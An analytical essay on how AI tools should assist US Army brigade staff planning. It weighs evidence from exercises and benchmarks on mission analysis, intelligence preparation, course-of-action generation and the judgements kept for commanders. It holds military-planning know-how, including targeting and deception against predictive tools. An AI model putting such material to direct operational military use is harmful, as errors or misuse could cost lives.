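In the AI output, the captains found wrong unit designations, phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their movement) in reverse sequence, and plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. Travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as validated. The captains gave no error count, and their account could not include mistakes that nobody caught.

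All of these errors pass the first test, because an officer with the original order, a map and a calculator can find each one. They pass the second only until the order goes out. If the brigade in the earlier example sent a battalion across the ford on a timetable that was off by 45 minutes, the soldiers might reach the far bank while their own artillery was still firing on it.

The exercise does not settle the third test. If the spoken order followed the usual timetable, the staff had a first draft by about the thirteenth hour, with ten hours left. The captains do not record how much of that time the staff spent checking. They note that the tools ran on an unclassified, connected network that no enemy was jamming, and they advise brigades to rehearse planning without the tools.

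### Six routine tasks

The tests give different answers for different parts of the staff's routine work, and sometimes for two parts of the same product.

| Task | Source to check against? | Error reversible in time? | Checking cheaper than doing? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting tasks from orders | Yes for stated tasks, no for implied ones | Until the warning order goes out | If officers read the order anyway | AI-led for stated tasks, AI-supported for implied ones |
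| Running estimates | Yes for figures, only partly for conclusions | Until a decision relies on them | For figures, if a sample is enough | AI-led for figures, AI-supported for conclusions |
| Timelines | Distances, speeds and deadlines | Until units move by them | Yes | AI-led |
| Synchronisation tables | The plan as the staff has agreed it | Until publication | Yes | AI-led |
| Order drafting | The planners' own words | Until publication | Yes, for the officer who devised the plan | AI-led |
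| Questions that probe a plan | None needed | A bad question does little harm | Yes | AI-supported |

Extracting tasks from a division's order seems well suited to software because the tool can cite a paragraph for each task it lists, and an officer can look up that paragraph in seconds. This check catches tasks that the tool invented or misread, but not tasks it left out, because those have no citation to look up.

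AI models appear to leave out required information more often than they state something false. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty recent models ten fictional crises, each in a packet of ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the analyses, which were graded by an AI model that the researchers had tested against human planners. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the sixteen main models, the analyses met 58% of requirements that a single document stated outright and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. They met 72% of requirements on constraints, their best category, but only 42% of those on identifying tasks. About 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. The rest were incomplete, misplaced or unclassified.

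One brief cited the same paragraph three times. The paragraph named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reviewer who checked the citations would have found a real source each time and passed the brief.

These scores may understate how useful the models would be to a working staff. The researchers had no human-written briefs for comparison, and eighteen of the twenty models scored higher when allowed to write more than 3,000 words. The test also covers joint planning, where the documents are broader than a brigade's. But the pattern of omissions was much the same in every model, so a validator should read the order as well as the list. Having each staff section read its own annex would keep that work manageable. An officer needs to work out the implied tasks. The order alone may not be enough for this, as Park and colleagues point out, because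 new information from the battlefield keeps changing the mission analysis.

A running estimate combines figures with a conclusion. The logistics officer can check the number of working trucks against unit returns, but whether the brigade can support the upstream crossing also depends on how much risk of breakdown the officer thinks is reasonable. Large volumes of reports are also hard to check. In ten days at Fort Polk, Bell's intelligence section received over 25,000 short reports of sightings, an average of more than one a minute, and processed all of them with AI. Checking each one would have taken at least as much effort as reading it. A validator can check a sample, plus every report that would change a decision, and the estimate should then mark which entries a person has seen.

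Timelines are simpler, but ordinary software is a better choice than a language model for the arithmetic, such as calculating a march time from distance and speed. The model can arrange the results, and the officer can check the inputs.

A synchronisation table shows what each unit does at each stage of the operation. AI can lead this work as long as it only transcribes decisions that the staff has already made. If nobody has decided when the engineers should reach the ford, the software may fill the empty cell with a plausible time, which is a planning decision. Instructing it to leave such cells blank and flag them would prevent this.

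Whether AI can lead order drafting depends even more on where the content comes from. The spoken method at Fort Polk works well because the software works from the planners' own words, and the officer who spoke them can quickly spot a distortion. A staff that simply asks a model to write an order for seizing a bridge has nothing comparable to check the draft against.

Probing questions need no source, because the staff can ignore a foolish one and lose only a minute. The plan remains the staff's own, so the work counts as AI-supported even if software writes every question. The main danger is that officers treat the list as complete and stop asking their own questions.

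### The staff college comparison

The US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, came closest to directly comparing a human staff with an AI-assisted one. A group of 14 students carried out mission analysis by the standard method with minimal AI support, while two students used AI agents for the same scenario. One agent produced the running estimates, tasks, facts, assumptions and risks. Another handled intelligence preparation, and a third combined their work into a problem statement, mission statement and timeline. A fourth made the briefing slides from the other agents' products. It had no access to the original documents, so it could not restore anything the other agents had missed.

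The 14 students took about 5 hours (the separate times in the account add up to 5.5) and the AI team took 2, or roughly 70 person-hours against 4. The AI team spent one hour setting up the agents and one hour generating the products. The account lists no time for checking those products, while the students' time includes half an hour of rehearsal.

The AI briefing was 60% equivalent to the human students' briefing, or 90% excluding slides that relied heavily on visuals. The intelligence section scored 30% because the agent could describe an obstacle map but not draw one. The AI briefing lacked risk assessments, which the account in Small Wars Journal attributes to the agents' instructions. The account also rates the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer and more concise than the students'.

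"Equivalence" is an awkward measure of quality. Full marks required an exact match with the human products, so an AI estimate would score higher for repeating a student's mistake than for correcting it. The score also gives too little weight to the missing risk assessments, because a commander cannot sensibly accept a risk that nobody has described.

This was a single trial with one scenario. Weist and Kepley, the instructor and the student who wrote it up, do not explain where the percentages came from or mention blind grading. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-class models, which date from 2025. The result is decent evidence that AI can draft the text of a mission analysis quickly, but it does not establish how good the text was, and it provides little evidence about current models.

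### What newer models do with maps and images

Newer models have narrowed the gap on maps but not closed it. *OmniMapBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps. GPT-4.1 answered 43% correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 75% correctly. Gemini got 88% right on questions that only required reading something off the map, but 63% on those that required several steps of reasoning. Scores were lower on topographic maps and aerial images, which matter most to a planning staff, than on tourist maps.

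A more recent experiment isolates one reason. Contour lines join points of equal height, and each printed height belongs to a particular line. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) kept every line and height the same and changed only which height was printed nearest to the point being tested. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 99% of the time when the nearest number belonged to the correct line and 59% when it belonged to the next line out. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 99% to 75%. Two of the researchers answered correctly 107 times out of 108 in a blind check. The misleading arrangement is common on maps of Japanese terrain with standard automatic labelling, where the nearest number belonged to a different line at 78% of the points the researchers could test.

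A model that reads the terrain around the bridge from a map image could therefore mistake a hill for a hollow and still describe it fluently. This fits Bell's complaint that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", although the Fort Polk tools may not have been as capable as the newest models.

Conventional mapping programs, however, can calculate slopes exactly from the digital elevation data that armies hold, so software does not have to read terrain from pictures. *Automating Military Terrain Analysis* (2026) presents a scripted toolbox that produces repeatable terrain products and obstacle maps for intelligence preparation. A fixed script looks safer than an AI agent that chooses its own sequence of mapping operations. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test built on the work of mapping professionals, the best of six agents fully solved 32.7% of the tasks, and most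 failures came from steps that the agents omitted or put in the wrong order.

AI tools can now draw the diagrams that the staff college's agents could not. Instructors at the college teach this use but warn that planners must review the output for invented content. Their paper *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) shows two AI versions of a hand-drawn diagram as an example of work that needs this review.

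### Intelligence preparation, step by step

ATP 2-01.3, the Army's manual on intelligence preparation, divides the process into four steps. The staff defines the operational environment, describes its effects on operations, evaluates the threat and determines what courses of action the threat may take.

Defining the environment should be AI-supported. The division has usually set the boundaries of the brigade's own area, but the intelligence officer decides how far beyond them to look. For example, there may be a dam forty kilometres upstream that the enemy could open to flood the ford. If the officer draws the area too tightly, later products will leave out the dam, and checking them against their sources won't reveal the omission. AI can list the available data, point out gaps and suggest features to include, but the officer should still choose what matters.

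AI can lead most of the terrain work in the second step. The main product is the modified combined obstacle overlay, a map that marks where slopes, water, vegetation and buildings slow or stop movement. A scripted tool can generate the map, and a language model can write the accompanying text. Checking both against elevation data and patrol reports takes an engineer or terrain analyst far less time than drawing the map by hand. The reviewer also has to check the age of the data, since an exact calculation from old data can still produce a wrong map.

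The second step also covers civilians, and that part should be AI-supported, because no database will show the brigade how villagers will react when a battalion blocks their only road. Lastovka, a Lithuanian army captain, warns in *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process* that bias is a particular danger here, because a system may leave out relevant indicators or work differently in towns and in the countryside.

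In the third step, the staff compiles what it knows about the enemy's units, equipment and usual methods. AI can lead this work because each entry can be traced to a manual or intelligence report, and an intelligence officer can correct mistakes before anyone plans from them. The officer also has to check how certain each entry is. In the known-facts section of their briefs, the models tested by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made 44% of the mistakes that graders were checking for, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. Each entry should therefore keep its source and level of confidence. The officer, with AI in support, should judge whether the enemy still fights by its manual after months of losses.

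AI should at most support the fourth step, predicting what the enemy will do. This step fails all three tests. No source contains the answer when the staff needs it, the staff may not discover an error until the enemy attacks, and the only thorough way to check the prediction is to redo the analysis.

### Deception and missing data

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes another group at the staff college that tried AI on this task. The students, who had no intelligence officer, gave Claude the documents for a fictional war and then forty scripted reports, one at a time, and asked it to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. By the end, Claude gave a 60–65% probability to an envelopment along one route and 30–35% to an attack along another, where the enemy had heavy bridging equipment. The students thought Claude should have given the bridging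 equipment more weight.

Noll and McConnell do not report which course the enemy took. Even if they had, one outcome could not show whether a 60% forecast was sound. Judging that requires many forecasts with known results, made in conditions similar to those in which the staff will use the tool, and wars rarely provide them.

An enemy who tries to mislead the staff makes the problem worse by producing some of the evidence. Suppose the brigade's software begins with even odds that the enemy reserve is north or south of the bridge. Each sighting of vehicles in the north is twice as likely if the reserve is there. Five independent sightings double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If all five reports describe the same column, the odds double only once, and the probability is 67%. If the column is a decoy that the enemy would display wherever the reserve is, the sightings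 carry no information and the probability stays at 50%.

The arithmetic is correct each time, but the assumption about where the reports came from differs, and a competent enemy works to make that assumption wrong. Collecting more reports may only increase the software's confidence, because all the sensors may be detecting the same decoy. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that predictive tools are vulnerable to deception and unable to predict rare surprises. Both weaknesses matter because an enemy has good reason to choose an action that looks unlikely from past data.

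Missing data cause the same error in a less noticeable way. No reports from the ford could mean that no enemy is there, or that cloud has grounded the drones. The students' instructions told Claude to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory, which is sensible but helps only if the gap is noticeable. Lastovka adds that staff with little confidence in their own ability are more likely to accept a predicted enemy course of action uncritically, and a unit short of intelligence officers is the most likely to want such a tool.

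Human analysts fall for decoys too, and neither staff college trial shows that officers predict an enemy better than current models do. The case for keeping the prediction human-led is that, if AI led this step, the validator would be approving a conclusion that nobody could verify in the time available. An officer who forms the prediction at least has to decide which reports to doubt, and can send a patrol to the ford to check.

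Noll and McConnell's students used the software reasonably within those limits. They did not change Claude's weighting of the bridging equipment. They kept its assessment alongside their own and challenged it as new reports came in.

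## Should AI write courses of action or only help the people who write them?

Once a staff has predicted what the enemy may do, it has to work out how to beat the enemy. This is the third step of the Army's planning process, and the one where people disagree most about AI. The three tests for AI-led work give no clear answer here. An officer can check a proposed river crossing against fuel returns and road data, and the headquarters can withdraw a bad option before the order goes out. But no source contains the right plan, and checking the options will not reveal a better one that nobody proposed.

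### How software generates a course of action

Most generators take in the mission, a map, the positions of both sides' units, and constraints such as deadlines, fuel and unit boundaries. They produce candidate plans, simulate each one against an expected enemy, and score the results. They differ mainly in where the idea for the plan comes from.

CADET, a tool that the US Army funded around 2000, left the basic idea for a course of action to people. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how an officer entered the commander's sketch and short statement as two to twenty main tasks. CADET broke these into smaller tasks, assigned them to units, chose routes, and estimated losses and fuel use. It also worked out likely enemy reactions and responses to them. In about 20 seconds on a laptop it produced a plan of up to 500 actions,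 which the officer then corrected. The whole job took 5 to 30 minutes, while three or four staff officers working by hand usually needed two to eight hours.

Kott and colleagues considered game-theory methods that find a strategy automatically, but rejected them partly because the finished plan had to follow the user's own concept. Nine judges, most of them serving senior officers, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing how each was made. Plans from the team's software, CADET, averaged 4.2 out of 10, and those from human staffs averaged 4.4. The grades had a standard deviation of about two points, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a full point. It is still reasonable evidence that software can fill in the detail of a human concept without an obvious loss of quality.

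*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) left the idea for the plan to the software as well. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo extracts from doctrine, the mission, the locations of four bridges and a list of every unit. The model returned a named plan with one command for each friendly unit, and a user could request changes in plain language. The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and seize an objective. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because it gave all its commands at the start, while the human could direct units throughout the battle.

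That best version included human feedback in the form of two fixed instructions. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second had the scout unit hold one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. These instructions are large parts of a plan, so people supplied much of what scored so well. The enemy was also undemanding, since the game's built-in program moved its ground units to fixed positions at the crossings and flew a fixed patrol.

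The scoring contained a military judgement about how many losses a success is worth. Each enemy unit destroyed added ten points to a plan's score and each friendly unit lost subtracted ten, with further points for crossing the river. If two plans get the same number of units across, one that destroys ten enemy units and loses six scores the same as one that destroys five and loses one. Few brigade commanders would see those plans as equal. Whoever sets the points makes that judgement, and the commander may never see it.

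In April 2026, Park and colleagues proposed a system that would automate all the stages. A language model would read the order, while other programs processed images and incoming reports. The system would combine their results into a map of the enemy, with solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for units inferred from enemy doctrine and terrain. It would then generate the feasible options, war-game them against the enemy's most likely action, and rank them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander would see the ranking and the reasons for it. The researchers have not yet validated the design. They want it to assist commanders, who would still make the final decision.

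If most of the enemy around the bridge is drawn in dashed lines, the ranking depends mainly on a guess. The researchers also suggest using the same model to generate both sides' options. This saves work, but a model that overlooks the upstream ford when planning for the brigade may also overlook it when planning for the enemy, and the simulated battle would then reveal neither mistake.

Testing against only the most likely enemy action also makes a plan look safer than it is, because a real enemy can choose a better response. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, held one side's plans fixed across 50 invented scenarios. Those plans won 92% of simulated battles when the enemy had one randomly generated response and 82% when it could choose the best of eight. The size of the drop means little, because the simulation was very simple and having eight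 responses to choose from was almost bound to help the enemy.

### What the Air Force measured in 2025

The best-known evidence that AI can write courses of action comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each of these experiments, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one kind of decision, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of military operators. The second and third sprints involved quite different tasks.

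| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Plan a sequence of actions for a battle problem |
| Software | Ten options in about 8 seconds | Options in under a minute, 97% of them viable for the best tool |
| People | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options viable |
| Weather | Some options ignored its effects | Organisers added its effects by hand |

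Two vendors in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, far more than a staff could read. Many were presumably small variations, since the task was only to match weapons to targets. A brigade planning its attack on the bridge needs perhaps three substantially different options, so the number of solutions is a poor measure of how much an AI helps its planners.

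Accounts of DASH 2's accuracy differ. The department described it as on par with human performance, and added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all the software's options were completely viable and that the errors were subtle. One example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software chose despite cloudy weather. A planner in a hurry could easily miss this error because the weapon suits the target but not the weather.

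DASH 3 came closer to real planning. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's options were 97% "viable and tactically valid" but gives no scoring rules for that phrase. Richards and Arrington take the phrase to mean, in essence, that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces.

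On that reading, the test covers feasibility but not other requirements of Army doctrine, such as suitability to the mission and acceptable losses. Three versions of a frontal attack on the bridge could all be viable despite heavy losses. A viable plan can also still need a lot of work. One DASH 3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

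The comparison also favoured the software in several ways. It set the best tool's 97% against 48% for the human options in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the company behind that tool had standardised all the data and translated the written material for its software in advance. The human participants received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but many were working outside their training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the operators under time pressure.

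Some of these conditions are realistic. Officers in war do face unfamiliar problems at short notice, and Ohlund observed that the people forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. But in war there may be no time to clean the data. DASH 3 also did not show that the tools had overcome the weakness Claude described, because its simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Henley reports that Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that finding does not cover planning errors such as sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

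Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The experiments have continued since then, and in May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools in a trial, according to DefenseScoop. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teaming between people and software, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another sprint in September. The 2025 figures therefore describe early tools, and their particular mistakes are a poor basis for a permanent rule.

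### The case for writing the concept by hand

The brigade staff at Fort Polk developed courses of action without AI. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built each concept by hand at the map. The three captains explain in their Modern War Institute article that during this step a headquarters decides which action will be decisive, where to mass its strength and what the reserve will do. The choice also depends on how much risk the commander considers acceptable.

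In the bridge example, the division orders the brigade to seize the bridge, but the brigade may realize that the enemy reserve is the real danger. If it destroys the reserve first, the bridge may fall easily. Officers often realize this kind of thing while drawing and rejecting options. A generator that starts from "seize the bridge" would return better and better ways to seize it, and the commander would have less reason to question the aim.

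Officers also understand a plan better if they made it themselves. CADET's users had trouble following its synchronisation tables, even though they knew the format. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but much less well for presenting someone else's. A staff needs to understand the plan once the fighting starts, because it has to know why the engineers were due at 0400 to judge what to do if they are late.

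The mission-analysis test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gives this position some support. Models did worst at anticipating the commander's choices, meeting 31% of the requirements on what information the commander would need and 38% of those on decision points and the places to watch. In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while secretly preparing for possible regime change. The analysis must keep the two apart, because mixing them would confirm the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. If a model misses that tension, every course of action it writes may be viable but politically disastrous. However, the test had no human baseline, so these scores cannot show that officers would do better.

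The Fort Polk exercise has a similar limit. The staff never asked AI to write options, so they could not learn whether AI-written options would have been worse. The captains call AI's minor role in this step their most important finding, but they chose that role beforehand. Their recommendation is also looser than their practice. It would bar AI from writing the decisive operation "without explicit human validation", which seems to allow an AI-written concept if an officer approves it.

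### The case for machine-made options and a smaller staff

Richards and Arrington draw a different conclusion from DASH 3: once people have prepared a problem, machines can weigh competing constraints and produce usable options fast enough that a headquarters needs fewer people. A smaller, more expert staff could disperse more easily and would emit fewer radio signals that help an enemy find it. The quality of the plans a large staff writes without AI matters less if its headquarters is likely to be destroyed.

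Others go further. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller command structures built around AI, on the grounds that China plans to disrupt American headquarters with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. An article published by American University (2025) predicts the end of traditional staff roles. Its author ran planning experiments at Marine Corps University and found that even basic language models could speed up staff estimates and add creative options.

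The weakness of current practice is also a good argument for having AI write courses of action. Staffs short of time examine too few options, and the humans in DASH 3 produced non-viable ones about half the time. A commander who can choose among several sound plans arguably has more real authority than one who receives a single plan from a tired staff.

A small staff is risky because it depends on its software. In the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief for one of the ten crises and four out of five for another. A headquarters with forty planners could carry on by hand, but one with eight might have no plan. Richards and Arrington warn that losing too many people would make a headquarters fragile, and they want the Pentagon to try the idea in one pilot headquarters first.

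It is less clear where the remaining experts would come from. Officers learn to recognise bad plans partly by writing them and having senior officers criticise them in detail. If software writes the options for ten years, the next generation of officers may have the authority to reject a bad option but be much less able to recognise one.

### The case for AI as a member of the planning team

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), two officers writing from a Finnish perspective, object to treating AI as a tool. They want AI agents to take part in designing an operation as critics, predictors, advisers and sometimes leaders. For a planning group of six, they suggest four humans and two AI agents, or three of each. The agents would fill different planners' roles, offer unfamiliar ways of seeing the problem, and keep generating possible enemy actions, from the likely to the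 improbable.

Liikola and Blomvall want AI involved before the humans have finished their concept, mainly because military staffs tend to think alike. When Russian soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament in February 2014, the operation did not fit the usual categories of war, protest or terrorism. By the time Ukraine could respond, more Russian forces were in place. Liikola and Blomvall argue that AI agents that do not share a staff's habits could have helped defenders recognise what was happening, though perhaps not prevent it. In their view, bringing AI in later wastes its main advantage, because the staff has already settled on a way of seeing the problem.

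The argument is weakest in assuming that AI escapes institutional habits. Language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal of military doctrine, and COA-GPT's designers deliberately gave it doctrine. Six agents running on one model may also produce more similar ideas than six officers would. Liikola and Blomvall report no experiment of their own, but they cite a study of simulated emergency response. In that study, teams with AI were more efficient and had better shared awareness than all-human teams, but their members felt less sure that they understood the situation in the same way. Liikola and Blomvall also warn that too much AI autonomy could obscure who is accountable. With three agents among six planners, it would be hard to tell afterwards who had come up with the plan.

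These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of problem. The DASH participants received the commander's intent, a list of weapons with their chances of success, and a defined task, whereas the Fort Polk staff had to work out what the task was. When people have settled the aim and the data are complete, as in rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, it seems reasonable for AI to lead in listing options and for a competent validator to check them. Those conditions rarely hold when a brigade starts work on its main concept.

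### When planners chose to use AI

In 2024–25 the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model for four of its five planning exercises, without telling them where to use it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, reports the results from surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the model most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less when they developed and compared courses of action. The few who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly, perhaps because they had become better at prompting it or because less satisfied users had stopped.

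Students also used AI more readily outside their own field. An artillery officer playing a logistics or information planner was much keener to use it than when planning artillery. In the final exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they often found the AI's output redundant and tended to ask the person sitting next to them.

Chapa and Cantu conclude that AI is most obviously useful when a team is widening its range of ideas or a member lacks expertise. This pattern reflects students' preferences, though, which may not match where AI helps. It is also slightly worrying, because people who rely on AI most where they know least will miss subtle errors like those in DASH 2. An artillery officer filling a logistics post, for example, probably would not notice that a fuel plan ignores the hills, though a logistics officer might. A headquarters could reduce this risk by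 letting anyone request an option but requiring the relevant specialist to validate it.

The two authors recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's at every step, with fixed points where a team must do so. This differs from both the Fort Polk practice and fully automatic generation. The officer still produces an analysis and tests it against the AI's version.

### Do people and AI do better together?

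*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. That shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but not negligible.

Combinations of people and AI tended to beat either alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, probably because people could not tell when to overrule it. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved making a decision than in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The gain in creative tasks was statistically uncertain, since only about a tenth of the results came from them.

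If the DASH 3 figures carried over to brigade planning, a tool that is right 97% of the time might do worse when a planner who is right 48% of the time adjusts its output, which would weaken the case for keeping humans involved. However, developing a course of action is partly creative, and the planner must also judge whether the plan serves the right purpose, which a viability score does not measure. The pooled experiments also had clear measures of success, and most did not involve a team or an enemy.

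More recent experiments on creative work had mixed results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble work on real product-development problems. People working alone with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it, which supports the case for smaller staffs. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. That is a serious drawback for a staff that needs distinct options, and an enemy with a similar model might predict the options that are alike.

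### Sketch first, then bring in AI

A middle answer is to let AI add options and look for weaknesses in all of them, but only after people have framed the problem and sketched options of their own. At the bridge, the commander and a few planners would first spend perhaps half an hour writing down what the operation is for, what they are willing to risk, and two rough concepts. They would then give the software the purpose and constraints, but not their sketches, and ask for different ways to do the job. In a separate step, they would ask it to play the enemy against every option, including its own.

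The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. This effect, called anchoring, also appeared in a game at the Army War College. Sketches made beforehand give the staff a record of its own thinking, so if the software then proposes the ford, the officers can see that they missed it and ask why. Keeping the sketches from the software also makes it less likely to return polished versions of what the staff already believes.

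Under this arrangement, course of action development stays AI-supported. If the staff wants to adopt an option the software added, an officer should first redraw it on the map and explain it to the commander without the screen. An officer who can't do this hasn't understood the plan. If the staff adopts the software's version unchanged, that option is AI-led and needs a validator.

The best evidence for using AI to find weaknesses in a plan comes from an Army staff college trial, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. Students used a language model to judge the results of a war game. In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies, and the model put the friendly force at 75% strength and the enemy at 40% afterward. The students thought this was far too optimistic. The model's explanation cited the full air and artillery support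 specified in the plan, but the students had unconsciously assumed that this support would be weak. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the model put friendly strength at 55%.

The exchange exposed an assumption that could have ruined the plan, but the reruns showed only that the model's results followed from its inputs, not that 75% was the right answer. The trial also revealed a problem with the sketch-first method. When the students described every friendly action in detail, the model consistently favoured the friendly side. When they gave it only the main effort and key tasks, its results seemed more realistic to them. A staff that describes its own concept in detail may therefore get an overly favourable assessment of it. It should keep the description short and describe the AI's options in the same amount of detail.

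The staff must also confirm that the software uses the frame it receives. Vidra and colleagues found that a setting meant to frame each scenario had no effect on the plans in their early version, because the software stored the setting but did not use it. A simple check is to change the commander's purpose from seizing the bridge to destroying the reserve and see whether the options change in a sensible way.

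Liikola and Blomvall could fairly object that people who sketch first may become attached to their sketches and treat later AI ideas as a formality. A partial remedy is to have one planner work with AI from the start, separately from the rest, and compare the results. Sketching first also takes time. Half an hour is easy to spare in a 23-hour planning cycle but impossible when aircraft need a new base in ten minutes. For such urgent problems, it makes more sense to agree the aims and limits in advance and let AI generate options within them.

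No published experiment directly compares these arrangements for brigade planning. A useful one would give trained staffs, working in their own fields, the same problem, the same raw documents and equal time. Some would plan without AI, some would review AI-written options, some would sketch their own options before using AI, and some would start with AI and edit its work. The organisers would also submit unedited AI-written options. They would plant a few subtle errors, such as week-old terrain data that wrongly shows a ford as closed, and have a thinking opponent fight the resulting plans. Judges who did not know the source of each plan would grade how well it served the mission and how much the options differed. Halfway through the battle, the organisers would cut off the software to see which staffs could adapt their plans.

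Sketching first would be justified if the staffs that did it caught more of the planted errors, offered more distinct options and adapted better, without delivering their orders much later. If the untouched AI options beat all four groups against the thinking opponent, across many different problems, plan quality would no longer be a reason for humans to write courses of action. The remaining reasons would be responsibility and keeping officers able to plan.

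## Which judgements are kept for humans, and why?

A staff that let AI write all its courses of action would still need someone to choose one and answer for the choice. In the Modern War Institute article, the three captains report that nobody on the brigade staff at Fort Polk used AI to determine the commander's intent, select the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The list largely repeats the commander's duties in Army doctrine, with the use of force and the signature added. The captains call these functions nondelegable to machines. They say no regulation required this restriction. In their view, officers are commissioned to carry this responsibility.

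Commanders delegate several of the functions labelled "nondelegable to machines" to other people. A brigade commander can let a battalion commander call for artillery within set limits, and can leave the operations officer to authenticate an order that the commander has approved. The label rules out delegating these functions to software, but it doesn't settle whether AI may inform each judgement. A brigade could reasonably decide that as follows.

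| Judgement | What the person decides | AI help that leaves the judgement intact | AI help that would take it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | What the operation is for and what counts as success | Putting the commander's spoken words into the Army's format | Proposing the purpose |
| Decisive operation | Which action will settle the fight, and so where to mass strength | Testing a concept that the commander has already sketched | A ranked list with a winner at the top |
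| Risk acceptance | Whether the purpose is worth the likely losses | Estimates of likelihood and loss, with their sources | A recommendation to accept, with the reasons already written |
| Authorising force | Whether to attack this target now, given who else is there | Checks on the target data and on civilians nearby | Approval by default if nobody objects |
| Signing orders | That the order is the commander's own and binds subordinates | A search for contradictions and missing tasks | An automatic signature |

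AI help with the commander's intent follows the spoken method from Fort Polk. The captains complain that intent often gets lost as staff officers rewrite it. Software working from a transcript may preserve it better, but only if the commander has said what the operation is for.

The signature differs from the other four items on the list because it makes those judgements binding on the battalions without adding any judgement about the enemy or the ground. If the person signing never made those judgements, the signature adds little more than a name to the order.

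### Who may accept which risk

Risk acceptance has the most detailed rules of the five judgements. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) sets out five steps: identify the hazards, assess them, develop controls and make risk decisions, implement the controls, and supervise and evaluate. A control is any action that removes a hazard or reduces its risk, such as clearing mines from a road. The first two steps make up risk assessment. In the third, a person makes the risk decision by determining whether to accept the risks of an action that he or she "will take or will direct others to take".

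The staff assesses the risk of each harmful event on a grid with five grades of probability, from frequent to unlikely, and four of severity, from catastrophic to negligible. Of the twenty combinations, three count as extremely high risk, five as high, five as medium and seven as low. The staff then works out controls and rates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those controls in place. The commander decides based on that second rating.

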